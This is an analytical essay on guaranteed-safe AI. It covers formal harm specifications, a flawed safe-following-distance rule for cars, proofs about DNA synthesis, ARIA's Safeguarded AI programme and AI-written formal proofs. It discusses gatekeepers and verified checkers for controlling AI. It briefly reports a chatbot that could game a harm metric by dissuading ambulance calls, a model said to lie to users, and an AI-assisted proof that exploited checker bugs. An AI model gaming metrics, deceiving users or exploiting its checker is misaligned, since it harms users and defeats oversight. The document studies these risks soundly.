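Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and the person receiving it. One could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure, such as how many users later need emergency care, may stop tracking harm once a system optimizes for it. For example, the chatbot could lower that number by persuading people not to call an ambulance.

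The paper also cites a formal definition of harm by Sander Beckers and others. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some default. This is precise once someone has chosen the default and a way to measure how good outcomes are. But suppose a medical AI recommends the cheaper of two treatments and the patient recovers slowly. The AI did harm if the default is the better treatment, but not if the default is no treatment.

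Part of the proposal's answer is to specify less. A program that translates code from one language to another should preserve what the code does and avoid listed kinds of security flaws, and this can be specified without defining harm in general. Specifications can also be stricter than necessary, for instance by forbidding a system to influence anything outside its task. This is convincing for systems with a narrow purpose. For a household robot, however, the paper's example of a specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which is still the informal requirement.

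For broader systems, the authors suggest learning the specification from data or using neural networks to represent concepts such as harm. They acknowledge that even unlimited data about people's choices may fit several sets of preferences. If a neural network represents harm, a proof would establish only that the system avoids whatever the network classifies as harm. Our confidence in that classification would have to come from tests, which the authors consider insufficient for dangerous systems.

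They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should aim for, so theirs is not the only one with this difficulty. This is largely true, but the difficulty matters more for a method that offers guarantees. A developer who trains a chatbot on human ratings and then tests it does not have to claim that the ratings define harm, whereas a guarantee that the chatbot will do no harm is only as reliable as its definition of harm.

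Their most promising suggestion is to have AI systems search for cases where two proposed specifications disagree. People find it easier to judge a concrete case than a formula, and a case nobody had thought of could reveal an omission like the peanuts missing from the bakery's list. People may still disagree about the case. The authors say that collective deliberation should ideally determine which risks are acceptable, and they see an advantage in a written specification that outsiders could read and challenge. However, most citizens cannot read formal logic, so they would have to rely on experts to check whether the formula matches what they agreed.

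## Is the model true to the world? Self-driving cars and DNA synthesis

A certificate for a machine part is worthless if it relies on vibration measurements that engineers took on a quiet day. Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect such errors to be normal because they doubt that anyone can describe the world outside a machine accurately enough. Fetzer raised this objection to program verification in 1988, but it applies more strongly to the AI proposals, whose proofs would have to cover traffic, laboratories and human bodies. Self-driving cars and DNA synthesis machines are a fair test of the objection because advocates chose these examples themselves.

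### Three layers of a provably safe car

A 2024 forum post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, replies to people who think proofs are useless for physical systems that have to deal with other people. It makes no claim about AI safety in general, and it concedes that engineers have largely solved the problem of safe driving by other means. The proposed car has three layers:

- an operating system kernel with a proof, like seL4
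- sensors whose failure rates engineers have established in the usual way, with error detection and spare parts
- a small program with a proof that it never lets the car break a formal rule of safe driving

A neural network can drive the car, but the small program blocks any command that would break the rule, so nobody has to prove anything about the network.

The rule, called responsibility-sensitive safety, comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. By its estimate, road tests would need some 30 billion miles to show that a car meets this target, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. The paper also points out that no car can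 guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The rule therefore guarantees only that the car will never cause an accident, and the paper bases its definition of causing one on the legal duty to take reasonable care.

### Calculating a safe distance

The simplest part of the rule is about a car that follows another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the following car is still accelerating. Let v be the speed of the following car and u the speed of the front car. The rule also needs four assumptions:

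- t, the following car's reaction time
- a, its greatest acceleration during that time
- b, the weakest braking it can count on afterwards
- B, the hardest braking of the front car

A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The following car first covers vt + ½at² while it reacts, and by then its speed is v + at. The safe gap is its whole stopping distance minus that of the front car:

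gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then

gap = 15 + 0.25 + 961/8 − 900/16 ≈ 79 meters.

If a wet road cuts the following car's braking to 3 m/s², the third term rises from about 120 to 160 meters, and the gap grows to about 119 meters.

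The proof uses an invariant, like the one for the elevator. The car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car may take its reaction time but must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows enough room for this, so the car avoids a collision each time. Other parts of the rule cover lane changes, right of way and blocked views. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) is one example of research that still builds on the rule.

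However, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found cases where the formula gives too small a gap. Suppose the following car has the better brakes, with b at 8 and B at 6, and nothing else changes. The formula gives 0.3 meters. But by the end of the reaction time, the front car has slowed to 27 m/s and the following car has sped up to 31 m/s, shrinking the gap by 1 meter. It shrinks by another 4 meters before the speeds are equal, so the safe gap is 5 meters. The formula compares only where the cars would stop, so it misses that they would collide before then.

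The original proof assumes that the following car brakes less hard than the front car, but the theorem does not state this condition. A proof assistant would have rejected the theorem without the condition. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since used the rule as a case study in formal verification.

### What the car's proof leaves out

Suppose a car keeps a 79-meter gap on a road it takes to be dry, but the road is wet and it can only brake at 3 m/s². If the car in front makes an emergency stop, the following car hits it at 15.5 m/s, or about 56 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it only covers cars that can brake at 4 m/s².

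Koopman and colleagues list many things that affect braking, including slopes, curves, worn tires and overheated brakes. Rain may reduce the front car's braking too, and if B falls from 8 to 6 in the example, a gap of about 100 meters is enough. But the following car can't rely on this, because in snow the front car's tires may be on a cleared track while its own are on ice. For two cars at 25 m/s, their table gives a gap of about 40 meters when both have good grip, and 727 meters when the following car is on ice and the front car can brake extremely hard. Few people would want a car that always kept the larger distance.

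They suggest dividing driving conditions into narrow classes, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, with a separate proof for each. The uncertainty then lies in whether the car has picked the right class. Engineers can use evidence such as weather reports to help decide this without weakening the proofs, although the division itself does not reduce the uncertainty.

The formula also needs correct measurements of distance and speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing systems for every object. If each system misses a car once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both miss a car in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as fog, both fail together about once in a million hours. Only data on the sensors and the weather can establish whether the failures are independent.

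According to *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), the proof also requires everyone in traffic to meet certain constraints, including the drivers of unverified cars. The forum post also assumes that no pedestrian jumps out illegally and that no lightning or meteor strikes the car. If another driver breaks the rules and causes a crash, the guarantee still holds, because it only covers whether the verified car is to blame. That is useful to a court or an insurer, but a passenger also wants to know the chance of getting hurt, which the proof doesn't provide.

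### Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless

A DNA synthesizer builds DNA molecules from a sequence written in a four-letter alphabet. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to require proofs of safety covers these machines and would let design software release only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues describe two weaker guarantees. In one, a verifier shows that the risk of a sequence being used harmfully is below a cautious limit. In the other, a machine provably cannot make certain pathogens.

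These proposals require very different amounts of biology. With a fixed list of pathogens, the machine's software can compare each order with the list and refuse any match. Proving that it always does so involves only strings of letters and is an ordinary task in program verification. Biologists still have to write the list, and the hardware has to obey the software. Such a proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed, or harmless-looking pieces that someone joins together later. A proof that a sequence is safe for humans would have to cover both, which requires a model of what any sequence could do in a human body.

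Andrew Dickson, who criticized both proposals in 2024, argued that nobody will have such a model soon. A proof needs rules to start from, and biology has no complete set of them. Dickson thought that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would mean simulating the virus and a whole body for years. One of the most advanced simulations, from 2022, covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Scientists at Google had spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson added that a buyer could not easily tell whether their synthesizer matched the one in the proof. Dickson expected AI to help find proofs but saw little sign that it would soon supply the missing models and data.

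Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of a popular software-testing tool, made a related objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He thinks the DNA proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He mentioned that scientists had recently discovered a kind of RNA in the human gut and had little idea what it does. Nobody could have included it in a model before that discovery.

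Both critics are right about the demand for sequences that are provably safe for humans and about a general limit on risk, but their objections are much weaker against a machine that checks orders against a list.

### Omohundro's and Dalrymple's replies

Omohundro replied that critics had reversed the argument. He and Tegmark claim that if a system guarantees a property, then a proof of this exists and is worth writing down where practical. They do not claim that formal methods can guarantee any property one might want. Their 2023 paper supports the claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every situation that fits the axioms has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.

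This works for a computer with finitely many states if the axioms describe it fully, but it does not work for biology. Suppose the axioms describe a molecule but leave out the protein it acts on in the body. Then no proof can show that the molecule is harmless, even if it is. The theorem only implies that the molecule does harm in some imaginable body consistent with the axioms. In his reply, Omohundro explains why a proof is worth having, but not where the axioms would come from.

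Dalrymple gave a more useful answer in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that people often mistake a world model for a simulator. No model can predict the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. Such proofs could use limits on energy. For example, if someone pulls a weight on a spring 10 centimeters from its resting point and lets go, the weight will never be more than 10 centimeters from that point, because its energy cannot increase. This argument doesn't require calculating the weight's path, and it holds for any amount of friction. For larger systems, engineers could prove that each part behaves well as long as its neighbors do, and then combine the results.

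He also argued that the scientific theories that matter for infrastructure are simple and well tested, although the best designs may be too complicated for anyone to understand. A proof about such a design could therefore rest on assumptions that scientists can check. This is plausible for a power grid, though *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that sound simplifications of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

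This answers Dickson's demand for a full simulation, which many safety questions don't need. But deriving bounds requires a suitable quantity, such as energy, and nobody knows of one for the effects of an arbitrary DNA sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

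In the interview, Dalrymple no longer proposed to verify that a genetic code is not a virus, so he and his critics now largely agree about DNA itself. He would instead verify that an automated factory makes only protective equipment, such as masks. A barrier that keeps out particles protects people from an airborne pathogen whatever its genes are.

### What a safety margin can absorb

The car example shows how a proof can allow for an unknown quantity, in this case the front car's maximum braking, B. If the front car is assumed to be able to stop instantly, the last term of the formula disappears and the gap rises from 79 to about 135 meters, which is safe for every possible value of B. This works because engineers know which way to err and how bad the worst case is.

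No value of B covers a front car that moves backward. Koopman and colleagues imagine an icy valley where the front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back into the car behind it. Somebody has to think of this case and add it to the model.

For DNA, it is unclear even which choices are more cautious. A car is safer when it keeps more distance from the car in front, but a sequence is not necessarily safer when it differs more from a known pathogen. One could allow only sequences with a long record of safe use, but researchers often need new ones. The forum post suggests refusing anything doubtful and accepting many false alarms. That is sensible for screening, and one can prove that a machine screens every order. But without the biology that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds say is missing, nobody can prove how many dangerous sequences would still get through.

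Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each step, a system with a proof will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million per second, the bound for an hour's drive is 99.6 percent. Guaranteeing Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours this way would require an ε below about three in ten trillion per second.

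Engineers have to estimate ε from experience, so they still need enormous amounts of data even with a proof, but the proof makes the data easier to collect. They can learn how hard cars brake by watching ordinary traffic, and they don't have to start again when the software changes, unless the new software changes how other people drive. They have no good basis for choosing ε for dangers that nobody has thought of.

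This also helps settle Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that a model only moves the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. Moving the problem is worthwhile if the new problem is easier. It is easier for a following car, because the model replaces questions about a neural network with four numbers that engineers can measure and regulators can debate, but modeling the safety of any possible DNA sequence replaces one unsolved problem with another.

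### Monitoring the model during use

The monitors that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend can reveal an error in the model without identifying its cause. If a car brakes lightly and slows less than the model predicts, the model is wrong, whether the cause is oil, worn brakes or something nobody has considered.

The warning has to come early enough for the car to respond. A car that detects its weak brakes only during an emergency stop will still hit the car in front at 56 km/h. Widening the gap from 79 to 119 meters takes 20 seconds if the car drives 2 m/s slower than the one in front. Koopman and colleagues therefore suggest testing the brakes from time to time and driving more cautiously before a bridge in near-freezing weather. This works for gradual or predictable changes, but not for sudden ones such as a boulder falling onto the road.

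Monitoring helps much less with DNA. A synthesizer can check that it has built the sequence that was ordered, but it cannot observe what the molecule later does in a body. If screening lets a dangerous sequence through, the operators may not learn that the model was wrong until someone gets sick. They can then add the sequence to the list and block further orders, but that will not stop a virus that is already spreading.

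## The British Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the British government has been paying researchers to build world models good enough for safety proofs, which critics doubted anyone could do. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, committed £59 million to a program called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, a software engineer and lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the program and directed it until the spring of 2026. By then ARIA had canceled one of the program's three tracks and no longer counted on the international agreement that the original plan required.

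### The Open Agency Architecture of 2022

The program grew out of a plan that Dalrymple published online in December 2022, under the name davidad, as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He proposed to separate three jobs that AI developers usually train a single system to do. Some AI systems would help people write down a model of the world and their requirements, others would search for plans within that model, and others would carry the plans out. People would have to understand the whole world model, but they could leave the plans to a verified checker. The proposal depended on four hypotheses:

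- People can write and understand a world model that covers enough science.
- A limited set of formal requirements is enough to prevent a catastrophe, without a full account of human values.
- AI developers can train systems that the checker is able to verify, soon enough for a sufficiently large coalition to benefit from switching to this method.
- Time limits can keep a trained system from making its own influence permanent.

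If one of these hypotheses was false, Dalrymple expected people to notice before they used the system, so the plan would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". He had once believed nobody could use a formal model to prove anything about real-world effects. He now thought people could probably make good enough models, provided these also covered possibilities to which nobody could assign a probability.

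*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explained the proposal to a wider audience in April 2023. They compared the world model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, with people checking it line by line. Dalrymple told them that it would be one of the largest scientific projects in history but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They illustrated the second hypothesis by noting that one can protect people's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. They also warned that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and that the plan could fail if some refused or if AGI arrived early.

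In 2022 Dalrymple expected the work to take 5 to 10 years. He later recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that many people had thought this absurdly short, and that Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, had estimated 30 to 60 years. Progress on working examples was slow. In 2023 supporters published *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, but about two years later a commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* complained that nobody had built even a toy version, such as a simple video game. The commenter gave this as the main reason not to recommend such plans to policymakers.

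### The gatekeeper and its specification

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, replaced the 2022 plan with one that ARIA could fund in parts. Its central idea was a "gatekeeper", a process that every AI system would have to pass before anyone used it. Engineers would adapt several copies of a frontier model for different jobs. Some copies would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review each change as programmers review code. Another copy would search for proofs. Engineers would train a further copy until a small, verified checker accepted a certificate for it. The certificate would have to show that the probability of an unsafe outcome stayed below a set limit for every starting condition in the world model.

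The thesis gives an example of a specification. In simplified form, it requires that

P(someone suffers harm with the AI in control who would not have suffered it if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

The baseline for judging harm here is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose the AI manages a power grid and fails to prevent a blackout that would also have happened without it. The people who lose power don't count as harmed, so the certificate remains valid. Grid operators would therefore need a second requirement about keeping the power on.

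Dalrymple divided the program into three tracks, each meant to answer an objection. The tools track would address the doubt that anyone could formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning track would train a controller that was safer and performed better than uncertified ones, to answer the claim that certified systems could not compete commercially. The applications track would show that an organization would use such a system, for example to balance an electricity grid or manage a supply chain. In his thesis, Dalrymple looked for first demonstrations where scientists already agreed on the underlying science and could measure what they needed. This excluded problems like predicting the effects of an arbitrary DNA sequence.

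### Why the plan needed an agreement

A certificate for one company's AI system does not protect anyone from another company's uncertified system. The first thesis therefore aimed for a worldwide scientific consensus that people could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and that some of these systems could defend humanity against dangerous AI. This had to take less than 15 years, and certified systems had to deliver more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Dalrymple argued that under those conditions, rival companies or governments could agree to follow this path out of self-interest.

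An appendix supports this with a simple game. Two rivals each choose between safe AI and mainstream AI. Winning the race with mainstream AI and no disaster is worth 1, losing to such a winner is worth 0.1, and a disaster is worth 0. Mainstream AI leads to disaster with probability 50 percent, and safe AI with probability 0.6 percent. A player who chooses safe AI against a mainstream rival wins only 5 percent of the time. Safe AI is worth about 0.66, because the restrictions last ten years and reduce the economic benefits during that time. On average, a player then receives:

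| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, if both choose mainstream AI, each has an even chance of winning. That is worth 0.55 on average, and the 50 percent risk of disaster cuts it to about 0.28.

A player does best by matching the rival's choice. If the rival chooses safe AI, matching yields 0.66 instead of 0.51, and if the rival chooses mainstream AI, it yields 0.28 instead of 0.08. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player gains by changing course alone. Both players prefer the safe equilibrium, but by these numbers a player should choose safe AI only if the chance that the rival will do the same is above about 57 percent. A good method is therefore not enough unless each side also expects the other to use it. A later revision of *Safeguarded AI* added plans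 for cooperation with other countries, including joint workshops and shared funding.

### Category theory as a common language

The program's main technical bet is on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and how these relations combine. Scientists describe power grids with differential equations, epidemics with random processes and factories with diagrams called Petri nets. An AI system that affects several of these needs a world model that covers every one it affects.

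The first thesis gives the example of an epidemic lockdown changing the demand for electricity. Suppose one proof shows that a lockdown raises household demand by at most 10 percent, and another shows that the grid can handle any rise of up to 15 percent. Together they show that the grid will survive a lockdown, but only if "demand" means the same thing in both. If the first model works in whole days, it may limit only average demand, while the grid can fail because of a peak that lasts a few minutes. A common language would have to state exactly what each model means and provide rules for connecting models, so that the checker could reject invalid connections.

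ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) says that existing languages cannot adequately express probabilistic models of real systems or track changes to them, let alone express proofs about neural networks that control those systems. It also notes that every other part of the program depended on the new language.

Dalrymple wanted a language in which people could define and combine many modeling languages, because he did not want to settle in advance what kinds of things the world contains. It also had to handle both known probabilities and ranges of probabilities. A model might put the chance of a storm between 1 and 3 percent without favoring any value, and a proof would then have to hold for the worst case in that range. Category theory is a reasonable candidate for building such a language because electronic circuits, Petri nets and many other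 kinds of model are diagrams of parts and connections, and category theorists have general results about joining such diagrams. The program's second thesis compares the goal to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which most business databases came to use. Nobody yet knows whether a single language can be general enough and still practical for engineers.

### Projects and results by late 2026

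ARIA spread the theory work over many small teams, most of them at universities. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of these projects as closed, which may only mean that their contracts ended, and at least eleven as active. The closed projects include Ohad Kammar's in Edinburgh, on the core representation for the whole program, and one led by Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory of uncertainty behind the 2022 plan. The active ones include work on Petri nets and on supermartingale certificates, the type of certificate used earlier for the vibrating machine part.

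The teams were supposed to jointly write a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. In the summer of 2026, Dalrymple said on The Cognitive Revolution that it would appear in September and run to hundreds of pages. It does not seem to have come out by early December, and ARIA still lists it as an intended output. The other teams need this definition to finish their work, so a delay could hold them up too.

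Other parts of the program have produced some work. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the active projects, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Programmers have started writing Kolm, a database that checks proofs while many AI agents build them together, and they plan to connect it to Lean. In one of the application projects, the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses, according to ARIA's web page for the program, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple expects usable tools for world models at the end of 2027, when the program ends, but in the summer of 2026 outsiders had nothing to try.

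### The change of course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track first. It had planned to fund one large, secure institution to train AI systems for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so general models would soon have many of the abilities the institution was meant to develop. Shortly before the deadline for applications, he told colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive quickly agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the track, almost a third of the budget, to the tools.

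Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the next funding round for AI in physical infrastructure and redirected the applications track toward cybersecurity. It let the first-round projects finish as planned. The original idea had been to show companies a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. But ARIA now wrote on its web page that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI "might not be made openly available". If anyone can use such AI, a safer way to offer it does less to reduce the risk, and software that can withstand attacks becomes more urgent.

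Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet links between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. ARIA's incoming chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led the HACMS programme, in which hackers failed to break into verified aircraft software. The 2026 call for proposals had two tracks, one for teams building and verifying critical components and one for teams trying to break them.

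In the spring of 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before it began, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. ARIA usually appoints directors for three years, and its *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a normal result of this rule. Dalrymple had served almost three years, so the change of director is not in itself a sign that the program was in trouble.

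The program's second thesis followed in May. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the program changed direction because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents write verified software, and later verified control systems for infrastructure. Ammann hopes others will build the most important applications after the program ends.

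Neither reason is a theorem, and nobody involved reported that the certificates had turned out to be impossible. The program may still meet Dalrymple's 2022 schedule of 5 to 10 years, which would mean 2027 to 2032. But the date by which people would need the method changed. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple said that as a strategy for preventing someone from deploying an extremely dangerous AI, it "would need to have been ready now". The third hypothesis of 2022 had required a method soon enough to attract a coalition, and Kolly and Segerie had warned about this part of the plan in 2023.

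But the original plan could have failed even without a mathematical obstacle. ARIA canceled the parts that would have tested whether engineers can train a certified controller for a complex physical system and whether such a controller can outperform uncertified ones. These were the plan's most doubtful claims, and they remain untested. Proofs are easier in cybersecurity because programs follow rules that people wrote. Success there would extend what the seL4 team and others have already achieved, but it would be little evidence that anyone can model a power grid or a hospital accurately enough for a proof.

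### What Dalrymple kept and what he dropped

Dalrymple still considers the engineering sound. He told his interviewer that "not feasible" referred to the politics and the game theory, not the technology. His earlier work had assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt his method or an equivalent one. He no longer expects this, largely because of news reports in late 2025 that China was working to build its own advanced chip-making machines. He argued that even if the effort fails, China's leaders have reason to think it will succeed, so they have less reason to accept a general slowdown.

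He had named further causes in January 2026, in Vals and davidad, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*: governments had lost interest in AI safety and in cooperating with one another, and models that anyone can download kept getting better. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to limit misuse, for example by giving only vetted organizations access to the most capable models, because both could go on competing under such an agreement.

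His estimate of the danger has also fallen. According to the podcast's introduction, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 70 percent in 2022. In January 2026 he put it at 5 to 8 percent, and by the summer at less than 5 percent. In the game from his first thesis, if the other numbers stay the same and the risk from mainstream AI is below about 34 percent, a player does better choosing mainstream AI whatever the rival does. At 5 percent, a player whose rival chooses safe AI gets about 0.94 from mainstream AI and 0.66 from safe AI. If both choose mainstream AI, each gets only 0.52, so both would be better off agreeing to choose safe AI, but neither would have a reason to keep the agreement. Dalrymple made the same point without the numbers when he said that companies and governments would coordinate only if everyone knew the risk to be very high.

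He now expects both dangerous AI systems and a larger number of well-meaning ones. The well-meaning ones would use ARIA's tools to prove things to each other and would form a coalition against the dangerous ones. The tools would then be useful even without an agreement among governments. As with proof-carrying code, a proof could let an AI system use a stranger's program without trusting the stranger, but it would not show whether the stranger is well-meaning, so the coalition would need some other way to choose its members.

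Dalrymple expects so many well-meaning systems because recent language models seem to him to have understood what goodness is. He defended this view in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, who strongly disagreed. Dalrymple thinks that minds that reflect on their values tend to converge on the same idea of the good, and that human writing contains enough information to start a model in the right direction. He therefore expects models that help improve themselves to become morally better as well as more capable.

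His evidence comes mainly from long conversations with the models, and he admits he cannot pass it on to anyone else. The AI model Fable 5, which wrote the podcast's introduction, pointed out that its agreement with him proves little, because a model that had only learned which answers sound wise to people would agree just as one that understood goodness would. Vals, who interviewed him in January, objected that many users report that even the model he praised most highly regularly lies or leads them into mistakes. Vals added that a model that behaves well now could still go wrong in unfamiliar situations. A reader of that interview called his moral theory "only a promissory note" because it lacks important details, including whether its idea of the good is compatible with people flourishing in the near future.

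These objections are strong, and Dalrymple's own first thesis supports them. He argued there that even highly skilled testers give "very little assurance" about what a model will do outside the situations they tried. Friendly conversations cover fewer situations than a deliberate search for failures, and they are a poor way to find out how a model would use much greater power. He may still be right about the models, but this evidence cannot establish that.

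ARIA's program does not depend on his being right. Ammann assumes that people can use AI agents to help with formal proofs without trusting them blindly, because a small checker examines the agents' output. She lists as an open question whether current methods will keep more capable models under control through 2030.

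## Proofs written by AI and the problem of stating the right theorem

ARIA's program now depends on AI agents writing formal proofs that a small checker accepts or rejects. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this approach to make verification cheap enough for ordinary software. He argued that it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. Within a year, AI systems were writing proofs far longer than any that people had written by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. But a valid proof of the wrong statement is of little use, and AI has made it much easier to write proofs than to check whether their statements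 are the right ones.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The seL4 team had spent 20 person-years on a single kernel, which they wrote with the proof in mind. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verification had usually required years of expert work, which made it impractical for most real projects.

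The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by "fuzzing". A fuzz test is a short program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to a function in the library, such as one that reads XML files. A tool runs the test again and again on inputs it has generated, and reports any that cause a crash. Such a test already contains most of a specification, because it fixes which functions to call and what counts as a failure. To get a theorem, one only has to replace the inputs that the tool happened to try with all inputs up to a certain size:

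For every input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

An assertion is a check that programmers write into code, such as "this length is never negative". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 tests for which Claude proved a theorem of this kind. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have covered them all.

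Claude proved these theorems about compiled instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The trusted base instead includes mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux. The proofs do not cover the versions of the libraries that run on other processors, which most computers use.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq (the proof assistant formerly called Coq). A program of 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The seL4 proof needed about 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. Claude's proofs are therefore much longer for the same amount of code, although they establish less about it. Their length would matter a great deal if people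 had to write or read them.

Some of the theorems were false at first because the libraries had bugs. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used XML library. Such fixes need checking too, because deleting a faulty feature would also make the no-crash theorem true.

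OpenNET lists several dangers that the proofs do not address, including errors from parts of a program running at the same time, problems with libraries that a program loads while running, and hardware faults. The theorems also cover only the functions that the tests call, and only as the tests call them.

In November, Google DeepMind reported a project with a more demanding specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. That is 1/250 the length of the proof but three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code,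 so checking what the theorem means is still a substantial job.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Kleppmann's argument requires a checker that never accepts an invalid proof, but on 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean had accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar had produced the "disproof" with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days after it was published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False".

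De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the cause. In Lean one can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. Because the smaller trees sit inside another type, the list, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle the definition. Some container types have a parameter that their contents never use. The kernel dropped such parameters from the auxiliary type, so it never checked the values given for them. An expression of the wrong type could get through, which was enough to derive a contradiction. Lean's normal input routines catch the error, so the proof had to include a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

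The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker written by someone else in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the week-old version Kumar used had a different one, and the proof exploited both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug.

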